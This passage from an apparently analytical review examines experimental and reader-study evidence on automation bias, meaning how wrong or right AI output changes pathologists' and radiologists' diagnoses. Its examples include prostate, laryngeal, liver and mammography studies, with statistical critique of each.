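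Participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers conclude that participants gave less weight to poor advice but couldn't disregard it completely. Ordinary inconsistency would produce some of the same pattern, though, because participants whose first estimate was far off would tend to do better on a second attempt even without the AI.

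The best way to measure how often people change a correct answer for reasons other than the AI's estimate would be to add a group that saw no AI in either round. The existing answers could also be used. On patches where the AI's estimate was on the correct side of the 25 percent line, some participants who had been right without the AI may have switched to the wrong side. The AI's estimate cannot have led them to switch, so counting them would give a rough measure.

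### Time pressure and experience

Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to make negative consultations more frequent, but they counted 19 among the 280 estimates made with the countdown and 19 among the 280 made without it. With counts this small, the study could have missed a real difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

When participants followed the AI to the wrong side, their mean error was 27.79 points with the countdown and 19.42 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as more severe automation bias, but they give only descriptive figures because they had so few cases. The errors varied greatly within each group of 19. A rough calculation from the published spread puts the difference at 8 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −4 to 21, so the countdown may have made these errors worse or the difference may be due to chance.

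Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase across the 28 participants. People may rely more on the AI when hurried. But their unaided estimates were also less accurate under the countdown, and if those estimates were also less consistent, that alone could raise measured reliance. A 10-second limit per image also differs from the pressure pathologists usually face, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

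More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Estimated reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, or by 0.18 from the lowest band (under 5 years) to the highest (over 15). Only two participants were in the lowest band. The measure also combines reliance on good and bad advice, so the result does not show that experienced pathologists were better at recognising when the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that experienced pathologists may also underuse correct advice.

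Participants who were confident in their unaided estimate moved it slightly less towards the AI's, while those who were confident in their assisted estimate had generally moved more. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it. It is unclear whether confidence led participants to accept the AI's estimate or ending up close to it made them confident.

### When the AI agrees with a mistake

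A count of negative consultations leaves out every case in which the pathologist was wrong from the start. If the AI makes the same mistake, its answer looks like a second opinion supporting the wrong one, which is called false confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) takes the term from Rikard Rosenbacke's study of doctors assessing the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of those doctors revised a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors in the study.

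Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same effect in pathology by analysing 28 experts' estimates of tumour cells on 20 patches. This appears to be another analysis of the experiment in the automation bias papers, not a replication, because the design and the participants' ages and years of experience match. The researchers selected cases in which both the unaided and the assisted estimate were more than 5 points off. In 78 of these, the AI's number was within 15 points of the unaided estimate and all three numbers were wrong in the same direction. In another 139, the AI's number was more than 15 points from the unaided estimate.

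When the AI roughly agreed with the participant, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the statistical model and the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.25. When they disagreed, the AI's weight was 0.43 and the participant's was 0.47. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experts give more weight to advice that matches what they already think, which is a form of confirmation bias. They wrote in the preprint that AI "may fuel" this bias, but dropped the "may" in the version published in 2025.

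The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. When the AI's number and the participant's are close together, it is hard to separate their effects on the final estimate in a model, so the uncertainty in the 78 cases of agreement is large. The AI's weight was 0.17 higher when it agreed, but a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a margin of about 0.35 either way. Rosbach and colleagues also selected the two groups differently, requiring all the errors to be in the same direction only for the cases of agreement. And because every selected case ended in an error, the analysis omits participants who began with a mistake, saw the AI agree with it and corrected it anyway, so it doesn't measure how often false confirmation prevents a correction.

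The confidence ratings are more worrying. When participants were wrong, their confidence averaged 3.87 if the AI roughly agreed with them and 3.24 if it disagreed. The 3.87 is higher than the average of 3.64 across all assisted estimates, right and wrong. Some patches may have looked easier than they were, misleading both the participants and the AI. Whatever the cause, a pathologist who feels sure of a wrong estimate has little reason to ask a colleague or count the cells.

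Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. When a participant's first estimate was further from the AI's, the final estimate also tended to be further from it, but this link was somewhat weaker under the countdown (coefficient 0.56) than without it (0.65). They suggest that hurried participants may have accepted the AI's number whether or not it matched their own view, so that automation bias partly replaced confirmation bias.

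False confirmation may be much more common than negative consultation. In the lung experiment, pathologists who were already wrong ended up matching the AI's wrong diagnosis in 81 readings, compared with 12 reversals. The AI did not cause those 81 errors, unless it discouraged further tests that the pathologist would otherwise have ordered. But the pathologists also failed to catch the AI's mistakes in those readings, so a hospital that relies on their review to remove such mistakes should worry about false confirmation as much as about reversals.

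### Telling pathologists how accurate the AI is

Pathologists might judge better when to follow the software if they knew how often it was wrong and how it worked. Meyer, Khademi and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions*, tested this in an online experiment with 116 pathologists and pathology students. The participants assessed the Gleason grade of 12 prostate biopsies under three conditions: without AI, with AI recommendations, or with recommendations plus information about the algorithm's accuracy rate and how it reached its decisions.

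Participants answered correctly 92 percent of the time with AI and 87 percent without it, a difference of about half a biopsy per set of 12. Meyer and colleagues report an odds ratio of 13.30, but the two percentages alone give only about 1.7. The higher figure presumably comes from a model that adjusts for differences between participants or biopsies. Participants also decided faster with AI.

The additional information made no significant difference. Participants' reliance on the AI was related to their general beliefs about whether AI is useful, not to their opinion of the specific tool. Meyer and colleagues conclude that pathologists are willing to rely on AI "regardless of accuracy or explanations". This goes somewhat further than the result, because the experiment compared people who were told the accuracy rate with people who were not, and a non-significant difference does not rule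 out a modest effect.

Knowing the software's accuracy rate might also not help, because a pathologist who learns that it is right 95 percent of the time still does not know which biopsies are in the other 5 percent. To catch those errors, the pathologist needs evidence about the biopsy at hand. The coloured dots in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues provided some, yet participants still switched to the AI's side 38 times when it was wrong. Everyone in the AI round had access to the dots, so the experiment cannot show whether there would have been more such switches without them. Rosbach and colleagues warn that the dots could even lead to more switches, because explanations tend to increase people's trust in a system.

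## Reader studies: what happens on the slides the AI gets wrong

In a reader study, pathologists diagnose the same slides with and without AI, and researchers compare both diagnoses with one that specialists have already established. The readers see whole-slide images rather than the small patches used in the tumour-cell experiment, so they may have to find the disease as well as judge it. Tests of the software alone cannot replace these studies. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* compares a prostate pathology program with the consensus of 11 unaided pathologists, and states that this comparison cannot show how pathologists would accept, modify or reject the program's output.

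### Sequential and crossover designs

In a sequential study, as in a second read, the pathologist records a diagnosis before seeing the AI output and again immediately after. In a crossover study, the pathologist reads the same slides once with AI and once without, weeks apart. Some readers start with AI and others without it, so that practice on the slides doesn't favour either condition.

A sequential study gives the clearer record of changed diagnoses. If a pathologist calls a slide benign, sees a flag and calls it cancer a minute later, day-to-day inconsistency is an unlikely explanation. But the pathologist has also had a second look, which might have changed the diagnosis even without the flag. Expecting the AI output can also change the first reading, as it did for one pathologist in the English hospitals. A less careful first reading would make the benefit of AI look larger. Because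 the main search is over before the output appears, the design cannot show whether AI makes pathologists search less.

A crossover study can detect whether pathologists search slides less when they have AI, provided they see its output from the start. Its weakness is that pathologists may judge the same slide differently from one session to the next, which also affected the tumour-cell experiment. These changes largely cancel out in the total number of missed cancers, but not in a count of correct diagnoses that became wrong.

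### Paige Prostate: a flag after the pathologist's own diagnosis

The study behind the authorisation of Paige Prostate was sequential. According to the FDA decision summary reproduced by Innolitics, 16 pathologists read 527 slides, one per patient, 171 with cancer and 356 benign. As in the authorised workflow, they could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer". The FDA counted a deferral as a positive result, so sensitivity was the share of cancer slides that readers did not call benign. With the AI, it rose from 89.5 to 96.8 percent, a gain of 7.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4). Specificity, the share of benign slides that readers called benign, rose from 88.4 to 89.5 percent, which could be due to chance.

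*Clinical Validation of Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Pathology Diagnosis Demonstrates Significant Gains* (Raciti, Sue and colleagues, 2023) describes the same study, not a replication. It analyses all 610 slides, whereas the FDA's analysis left out 83 because the same patients had contributed other slides. Its abstract reports 18 pathologists, but only 16 completed the study. Paige funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

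Most of the gain in sensitivity came from deferrals. The totals here are calculated from the averages per reader in the FDA summary. Without AI, the 16 pathologists called a cancer slide benign 288 times. After seeing the output, they changed 44 of these diagnoses to cancer, deferred 169 and left 75 unchanged. Counting the full 7.3 points as a gain therefore requires assuming that further tests on the deferred slides would give the right answer.

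The FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower" than 7.3 percent. Many patients with cancer have it in several cores, so a pathologist who overlooks it in one may find it in another. In ordinary practice, pathologists can also order stains, which they could not do in the study. In its press release, the FDA noted that the study did not evaluate the effect on the patient's final diagnosis.

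The benefit also varied widely between readers. The median gain in sensitivity was 5.6 percentage points, but two pathologists who had found less than 75 percent of the cancers without AI improved by 24 and 19 points, together more than a third of the total gain across all 16 readers. Sensitivity ranged from 73 to 96 percent without AI and from 94 to 99 percent with it.

A flag can help pathologists find a small tumour they would otherwise miss. On one slide, a tumour of Grade Group 4, an aggressive grade, occupied only 2 percent of the tissue. Before the software marked the tumour, 12 of 13 pathologists called the slide benign and one deferred. Afterwards, nine diagnosed cancer and four deferred.

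### Pathologists with AI compared with the AI alone

Raciti and colleagues counted every deferral as correct, on both benign and cancer slides. Their results on the full set can be compared with both baselines.

| | Cancer slides called benign | Benign slides called cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists alone | 11.3% | 2.7% |
| AI alone | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Pathologists with AI | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The pathologists missed far fewer cancers with AI than without it, but slightly more than the AI alone. The AI missed five of the 190 cancer slides, so at most 80 of the roughly 103 misses that the 16 pathologists made with AI could have been on those five slides. In the other 23 or more, the pathologist dismissed a correct flag from the AI.

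The difference between 2.6 and 3.4 percent is too small to establish that the AI was better at finding cancer. The comparison is also unfair, because the pathologists could defer and the AI could not. On benign slides, the pathologists' review more than halved the false cancer diagnoses that the AI's output would have produced. But it also meant extra testing, since in the FDA's analysis the pathologists deferred on about 9 percent of benign slides even with AI.

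### How often wrong output changed a prostate diagnosis

The pathologists changed 797 of their 9,760 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output. They replaced a wrong diagnosis with a correct one or a deferral 341 times, and a correct diagnosis or a deferral with a wrong diagnosis 54 times. In the remaining cases, they changed 288 deferrals to correct diagnoses and 114 correct diagnoses to deferrals.

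In 15 of the 54 changes for the worse, the pathologist first correctly called a slide benign and then called it cancer. The AI had wrongly flagged the slide in 12 of these. In another four, the pathologist changed a correct cancer diagnosis to benign although the AI had classified the slide as cancer. Raciti and colleagues think these four were probably data-entry errors, though in one the software had marked the wrong place. The other 35 changes must have begun as deferrals. Since 46 of the 54 changes matched the AI's wrong output, including the 12 above, the remaining 34 must be among these 35.

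Wrong AI output led pathologists to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one 12 times. That is 0.1 percent of all readings, far below the 7 percent in the tumour-cell experiment, but both figures depend on how often the AI was wrong. In this study, the AI misclassified 27 slides and 16 pathologists each read all of them, giving 432 readings in which it could have misled someone. The 12 reversals are 3 percent of those readings.

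The 34 deferrals are easier to overlook. In each, a pathologist who would have ordered a stain saw the wrong output and settled on the wrong answer instead. If the slide held cancer, a message that the software had found nothing suspicious may have removed the doubt that would have led the pathologist to find it. Correct output resolved deferrals much more often, in 287 readings, but those changes affected different patients.

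When the software was wrong, it more often led pathologists to defer than to make a wrong diagnosis. Pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a deferral 114 times, and Raciti and colleagues attribute 112 of those changes to the software. On one benign slide, seven pathologists were right at first. After the software falsely flagged the slide, six deferred and one diagnosed cancer.

Raciti and colleagues argue that the 341 corrections were due to the software and not merely to a second look, because the AI was right in every one of them. If the second look alone had been responsible, and the corrections had been spread evenly over the slides, about 15 would have been on slides the AI got wrong, but none were. This is good evidence that the AI's output mattered. It also means that no pathologist who had overlooked a cancer on a slide the AI missed found it in the second reading.

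The study provides very little information about such omission errors. Four of the five slides that the AI missed showed atypical small acinar proliferation, a finding that is not enough to diagnose cancer. The fifth showed 0.2 mm of low-grade cancer around a nerve. The evidence on how pathologists handle a definite cancer that Paige Prostate missed therefore consists of 16 readings of one slide.

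### Laryngeal biopsies: a proposed diagnosis from the start

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) used a crossover study to test an AI system that assigns diagnoses. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals classified 115 biopsies of the larynx (the voice box) as non-dysplastic, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal tissue that can develop into cancer. No antibody stain helps distinguish these categories, so a pathologist who doubts the AI has to rely on the tissue's appearance.

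The two readings were at least two weeks apart. In the AI round, the pathologists could see the proposed diagnosis and a confidence score while they examined the slide, and they could switch on a heat map.

Across 312 readings of carcinoma slides in each round, sensitivity rose from 0.827 without AI to 0.888 with it, so missed carcinomas fell from about 54 to about 35. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report this as significant (p = 0.029), but they used a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. The more usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.058, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

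The AI alone missed six of the 39 carcinoma slides, or 15 percent. The pathologists missed 17 percent without AI and 11 percent with it, so together they missed fewer than either did alone.

Of the 35 misses with AI, 19 were on the six slides that the AI had also missed. Eight pathologists read each of those slides, for a total of 48 readings, so h0, the chance that a pathologist misses a cancer the AI has missed, was 19 in 48, or 40 percent. In the other 264 readings, where the AI had correctly proposed carcinoma, the pathologists rejected the proposal 16 times, so h1 was 6 percent. The formula for missed cancers then gives a break-even h0 of about 67 percent. The observed 40 percent is well below that, so the pathologists' review reduced the number of missed cancers.

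Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues call the 19 shared misses "induced errors", but the pathologists had also missed 14 of them without AI. In the other five, on four slides, they had recognised the carcinoma unaided and then missed it with AI. The AI's wrong proposals therefore added at most five misses to the 48 readings, or about 10 percentage points. The effect may be smaller, because some pathologists may have missed a carcinoma on these slides unaided and found it with AI. The paper does not report how many did.

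The pathologists had been right unaided in at most 34 of the 48 readings, so the five reversals mean that at least 15 percent of their correct judgments on these slides became wrong. Ordinary inconsistency could account for some of the five, since the two readings were weeks apart. The slides were ambiguous, with crushed tissue, tangential cuts or, in one case, carcinoma beneath a normal surface.

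Misses fell from 54 to 35 despite at least five new ones, so the pathologists must have corrected at least 24. The right diagnosis became more likely for patients whose carcinoma the AI recognised, but may have become somewhat less likely for those whose carcinoma it missed.

In the 16 misses on slides that the AI got right, pathologists relied on the AI too little. The paper describes 15 of these misses, and in each one the pathologist saw that the AI had correctly proposed carcinoma but chose high-grade dysplasia. The AI's confidence was high in 12 of the 15. A hospital that trained its staff only to distrust the AI might prevent some of the five reversals but cause more misses like these.

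Results for the other diagnoses also suggest that readers did not simply follow the AI. The AI recognised only 41 percent of high-grade dysplasias, but the pathologists recognised 61 percent both with and without it. Overall, they disagreed with the AI in 32 percent of readings. Only about 30 percent of those disagreements corrected an AI error, so willingness to overrule the AI was not enough on its own to protect patients.

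### Confidence scores

The confidence score measures the gap in probability between the AI's top two diagnoses. If the model gives carcinoma a probability of 0.48 and high-grade dysplasia 0.45, the score is low. The viewer displayed the score as a percentage labeled "high" or "low".

All six missed carcinomas had low scores, so the display gave a useful warning. According to Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, the less experienced pathologists did not heed it. A recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist without head and neck training accepted the AI's diagnoses of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue on slides that showed carcinoma. Two head and neck specialists also missed carcinomas but made less serious errors. One accepted the AI's diagnosis of high-grade dysplasia. The other changed the AI's diagnosis from low-grade to high-grade dysplasia, which was more likely to lead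 to treatment.

The contrast between novices and specialists is plausible but rests on a few readings by four people. The pathologists also never saw the AI's diagnosis without the score, so the study cannot show whether the score prevented other errors.

The results suggest that a laboratory could hide the AI's low-confidence diagnoses and lose little of the measured benefit. On slides with high-confidence predictions, AI improved the pathologists' agreement with the reference diagnosis from 0.731 to 0.809 on the kappa scale. On low-confidence slides, agreement was 0.522 without AI and 0.533 with it. Hiding the low-confidence diagnoses would also remove those that misled pathologists about carcinoma. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert instead.

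Neither measure would catch every error. The AI also classified three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence. The pathologists corrected all three, which suggests that this kind of overcall is easier to recognise than a missed carcinoma.

### Liver cancer: an early result

In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020) had earlier found that wrong AI output influenced readers much more strongly. Eleven pathologists and trainees at Stanford had to distinguish hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The distinction affects treatment because a liver transplant is a common option for hepatocellular carcinoma but is often ruled out for cholangiocarcinoma.

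The study used 80 slides, 40 of each cancer type. In the first session, participants read half of the slides with AI and half without. At least two weeks later, they read them again with the conditions swapped. To use the AI, they selected an area of tumour on the slide and uploaded it, and the program returned a probability for each cancer and a heat map. They had therefore seen the slide before the output appeared, but had not committed to a diagnosis.

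Accuracy was 0.898 without AI and 0.914 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate analysis of nine participants found a significant improvement, but it excluded two recently trained pathologists who did not fit the experience categories. Their accuracy fell from 0.969 without AI to 0.931 with it.

Large effects in opposite directions offset each other in the averages. Kiani and colleagues used tumour grade to measure difficulty, because poorly differentiated (grade 3) tumours have lost many of their identifying features.

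| | Without AI | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 (hard) | 0.760 | 0.947 | 0.310 |
| Grades 1 and 2 (easier) | 0.917 | 0.982 | 0.654 |

On hard slides where the AI output was wrong, the participants were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing between the two possible answers.

### The break-even accuracy

These figures can be used to estimate how accurate an AI has to be before it helps on hard slides. If p is the share of hard slides that it gets right, the pathologist's expected accuracy with AI is:

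0.947 × p + 0.310 × (1 − p)

Setting this equal to the unaided accuracy of 0.76 gives:

p = (0.76 − 0.310) / (0.947 − 0.310) = 0.71

An AI that is right on fewer than about 71 percent of hard slides would thus lower the pathologists' accuracy on them. The same calculation gives a higher threshold of 80 percent for the easier slides, because pathologists have little to gain on slides they already read well.

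Kiani and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 0.842 for the AI, which is above both thresholds. They do not report its accuracy on hard slides, but the published percentages and confidence intervals are consistent with 110 readings of 10 hard slides, with the AI right in 75 of them (68 percent). On this reconstruction, the participants were right in 84 of the 110 readings without AI and 82 with it, so all of the small overall improvement came from the easier slides. An AI can therefore look accurate enough on average and still not help with the cases where a pathologist most wants a second opinion.

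The 71 percent is only a rough guide to other software. The calculation compares accuracy on the slides the AI got wrong with average unaided accuracy on all hard slides, but the AI's errors may be concentrated on slides that people also find difficult. Part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.31 would then be due to the slides' difficulty rather than the AI's influence.

Kiani and colleagues also compared aided and unaided readings of the same slides, which takes difficulty into account. When the AI was wrong, using it cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter of the unaided odds (odds ratio 0.253, 95 percent interval 0.126 to 0.507). If that ratio, which they calculated for all grades, also held for hard slides, the participants would have correctly diagnosed about 64 percent of the misclassified ones unaided. The wrong output would then account for about 33 percentage points of the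 fall in accuracy, and the greater difficulty of these slides for the other 12.

A better AI would also change the figures in the formula. If its developers fixed the errors that are easy to spot, the remaining ones would be harder to spot, and accuracy on them might fall below 0.31. Pathologists might also trust the AI more. Both changes would raise the break-even point.

Participants chose which tumour area to upload, which complicates the results further. An unrepresentative area could have caused the AI's error and may also have misled the participant who chose it. Kiani and colleagues suspect that participants chose less carefully when the diagnosis seemed obvious.

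### Comparing the three studies

Wrong output seems to have misled pathologists less often in the Paige Prostate study than in the others.

| | Prostate | Larynx (carcinoma slides) | Liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings with AI | 9,760 | 312 | 880 |
| AI wrong | 432 (4%) | 48 (15%) | 139 (16%) |
| Pathologist also wrong, as a share of those | not reported | 19 (40%) | about 60 (43%) |
| Right without AI, wrong after wrong output | 12 (3%) | 5 (10%) | not reported |

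Marking a region may be safer than proposing a diagnosis, because pathologists can inspect a mark, and in the prostate study they had already committed to a diagnosis. But the studies also differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern.

One of them is that prostate readers with doubts could defer by asking for more tests, whereas the other two studies required a diagnosis for every slide. If the prostate readers had been forced to choose, some of the 112 correct diagnoses that they changed to deferrals would probably have become errors. Counting all 112 as errors, along with the 12 reversals, would raise the share to 29 percent, which is an upper limit.

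The AI's errors also differed in kind. Of the 432 prostate readings with wrong output, 352 involved a false alarm, which a pathologist can check by looking at one spot. All 48 readings in the larynx column involved a missed carcinoma. The liver study had only two possible answers, so every error replaced the correct answer with the other one.

Raciti and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a Paige Prostate prototype, with four weeks between the unaided and aided readings. Sensitivity rose from 74 to 90 percent, about twice the gain in the sequential study. However, the earlier study was smaller, used a less developed version and offered no option to defer, so the timing of the readings may not explain its larger gain. To isolate the effect of the workflow, researchers would have to give the same pathologists the same AI and comparable slides, showing the output before their diagnosis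 in one condition and after it in the other.

### What the slide sets leave out

All three slide sets contained much more cancer, or cancer that was much harder to diagnose, than a laboratory normally receives. About half of the cancer slides in the prostate study had tumours of 0.5 mm or less, because Paige selected small ones. A third of the laryngeal slides showed carcinoma. The liver set represented two cancers equally, although one is almost five times as common as the other. As in the breast-screening trial, a high share of cancers may itself change how people read.

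The number of readings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 48 laryngeal readings with a missed carcinoma come from only six slides, and a different six slides might have given an h0 of 20 or 70 percent. To fix this, researchers would need more slides that the AI gets wrong, rather than more readers, and such slides are scarce when the AI is accurate.

The pathologists also did not work under normal conditions. In the prostate study, they had up to seven days to read 610 slides twice, one slide at a time, without the patient's history or the other cores. Browning and colleagues consider controlled reader studies necessary but not sufficient to inform routine use. Sequential readings are possible with ordinary patients. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Gleason Grading and Prostate Cancer Detection*, specialists at two Dutch hospitals read biopsies from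 130 consecutive cases, first without AI and then with it. But the study used the unaided diagnosis as its reference standard, so it is hard to tell whether a change made with AI corrected a mistake or introduced one.

The software's developers ran all three studies that report reversals or accuracy when the software was wrong, and the pathologists used it only briefly. Bainbridge and others have argued that people search less as they come to trust a tool. If so, the effect would take months to appear, and a study that ends after two readings would miss it.

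## Experiments in radiology on marks, wrong suggestions and remedies

Like pathologists, radiologists search large images for small abnormalities, and many now use software that marks suspicious spots or proposes a category. Researchers have tracked radiologists' eye movements as they read with AI, deliberately given them wrong suggestions, and randomly assigned them to different safeguards. One of these experiments had 92 participants, more than five times as many as the Paige Prostate study.

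Most of the experiments use mammograms from breast screening, where cancers are rare. According to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers miss some cancers because they never look at the right spot and others because they see the abnormality and dismiss it. When researchers re-examined the earlier films of women whose cancer had appeared between screening rounds, they found signs of an abnormality in 16 to 27 percent of them.

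Differences between mammograms and slides limit the comparison. A radiologist can see a whole view of the breast on one screen, but a pathologist sees only a tiny part of a whole-slide image at full size. A pathologist who relies on marks may therefore never view the rest of the tissue at a useful magnification, so searching less could do more harm on slides than on mammograms. False marks are probably easier to reject on slides, because a pathologist can zoom in on the cells while a radiologist sees only a shadow. A radiologist who suspects cancer also recalls the woman for further tests, which usually end with a pathologist's diagnosis, but no such check follows a pathologist's false alarm.

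### Where readers look when software marks the image

In a study published in 2025, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without the AI program Transpara while a camera system recorded their gaze. Hall (2025) reports that with AI they looked longer at the areas containing lesions. They spent less time on the rest of the breast, but *Sharper Screening* (2025) adds that they covered as much of the image as they did without AI. Sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. RSNA (2025), the radiological society whose journal published the study, announced an improvement in accuracy. The improvement was a 4 percent rise in the AUC, a measure of how well readers' ratings separate cancers from normal mammograms.

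Spending less time on unmarked tissue helps when the marks are right. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the marks are wrong. They tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with marks from a commercial Lunit program. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

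On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. In the formula for missed cancers, h0 (the chance that the reader misses a cancer the AI missed) was therefore about 29 percent when they worked alone and 61 percent when they could see that the AI had not marked the cancer. In the worked example, where the AI misses 20 of 1,000 cancers, the review would miss 15.6 cancers at the lower h0 and 22 at the higher one. The AI's influence on the reader would by itself make the review slightly worse than the AI alone, rather than better. Both totals would still be far below the 100 cancers that the unaided pathologist misses.

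In the laryngeal study, h0 rose much less, from at least 29 percent to 40 percent. Those pathologists were classifying biopsies rather than searching for a rare finding, and they saw a warning that the AI's confidence was low. Either difference could explain the smaller rise, as could chance.

The missing marks may not explain all of the 32-point fall in mammography. All ten readers used AI in the second round, and by then they may have become more reluctant to recall anyone. The results on normal mammograms fit this explanation, since median specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent on the 14 that the AI had falsely marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they worked alone. Only two did so with AI, even though the software displayed three marks. Those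 marks had low scores, of 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured readers. A general reluctance to recall would also lower sensitivity on the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly, whereas reliance on the marks would not.

Eye tracking suggests that readers searched slightly less with AI. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected lesions to reduced search effort. But over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation, which seems too small to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them, a mechanism that Alberdi and colleagues had described. If so, making pathologists view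 every part of a slide would not prevent the same error.

The AI was also wrong on almost half of the mammograms in this experiment. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review covering 447,676 real screening examinations, reports a pooled proportion of false negatives of 0.12 percent or less, depending on the software's threshold. At that rate, readers at work would see a cancer that the AI had missed in at most about one in 800 examinations, compared with one in four in the experiment. Such frequent errors may have made the ten readers warier than they would be at work.

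Unlike these experiments, a large Swedish trial measured the overall effect of AI support, randomising 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would include those that both the AI and the reader had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). So any omission errors that AI caused did not outweigh the cancers it helped to find. Because the trial compared AI-supported reading with human reading, it does not show whether radiologists using AI missed fewer cancers than the AI would have missed alone.

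### Wrong categories from a simulated AI

In the best-known radiology experiment on wrong suggestions, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, on which a higher category means a stronger suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category rather than marks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A grant from the German Ministry of Health supported the study, whereas software developers ran the main reader studies in pathology.

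The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes the accuracy with right suggestions applies to the other 28 of the 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% |

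Inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. Because the experiment didn't compare either condition with unaided reading, it can't show how much of this gap came from wrong suggestions lowering accuracy and how much from right ones raising it. If these radiologists would have rated 55 percent of the mammograms correctly by themselves, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 35. The split also depends on whether the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms were harder than the others.

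Comparing the radiologists with the suggestions alone avoids this problem. Only the very experienced group did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion would have. The others lost more by rejecting right suggestions than they gained by correcting wrong ones. BI-RADS categories, like Gleason grades, are partly a matter of judgment, so some of the rejected suggestions may have been for cases on which good radiologists disagree.

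Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) found a similar result in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a study of 92 radiologists from Europe and Iran. Each radiologist gave 30 ratings, one for each breast on 15 mammograms. The researchers again wrote the suggestions themselves and made 8 of the 30 wrong. Radiologists gave the correct category 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong. Overall, 64 percent of their ratings were correct, compared with 73 percent of the suggestions.

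Even large errors in the suggestions influenced the radiologists. Two of the eight wrong suggestions were off by two categories instead of one, and the radiologists' own average errors were largest on those two breasts. Most of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so specialists might have resisted the wrong suggestions better.

The problem may lie in how doctors take advice in general. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. A colleague's provisional diagnosis might therefore sway a pathologist just as an AI output does, which matters if a laboratory proposes a second pathologist as the remedy.

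### False marks and experience

Very experienced readers seem to resist false alarms well. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless variants that resemble an aneurysm, such as an artery that divides and rejoins. Inexperienced readers called these falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Out of the same number of readings, the count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

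Dratsch and colleagues found the same gradient when the suggested category was too high. Inexperienced radiologists followed such suggestions significantly more than the other two groups did. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, by contrast, found that experience with mammography made no significant difference to the size of the errors.

Experience gave much less protection when the AI overlooked something. The ten British readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. This makes sense if expertise lies largely in judging abnormalities the reader is already looking at. An expert can recognise a falsely marked area as a harmless variant, but no mark directs the expert to a cancer the AI missed. If this explanation is right, assigning AI-assisted slides to a laboratory's most senior pathologists would reduce commission errors more than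 omission errors. The evidence for this difference is thin, because it comes from separate experiments, one of which probably had only three readers in each experience group.

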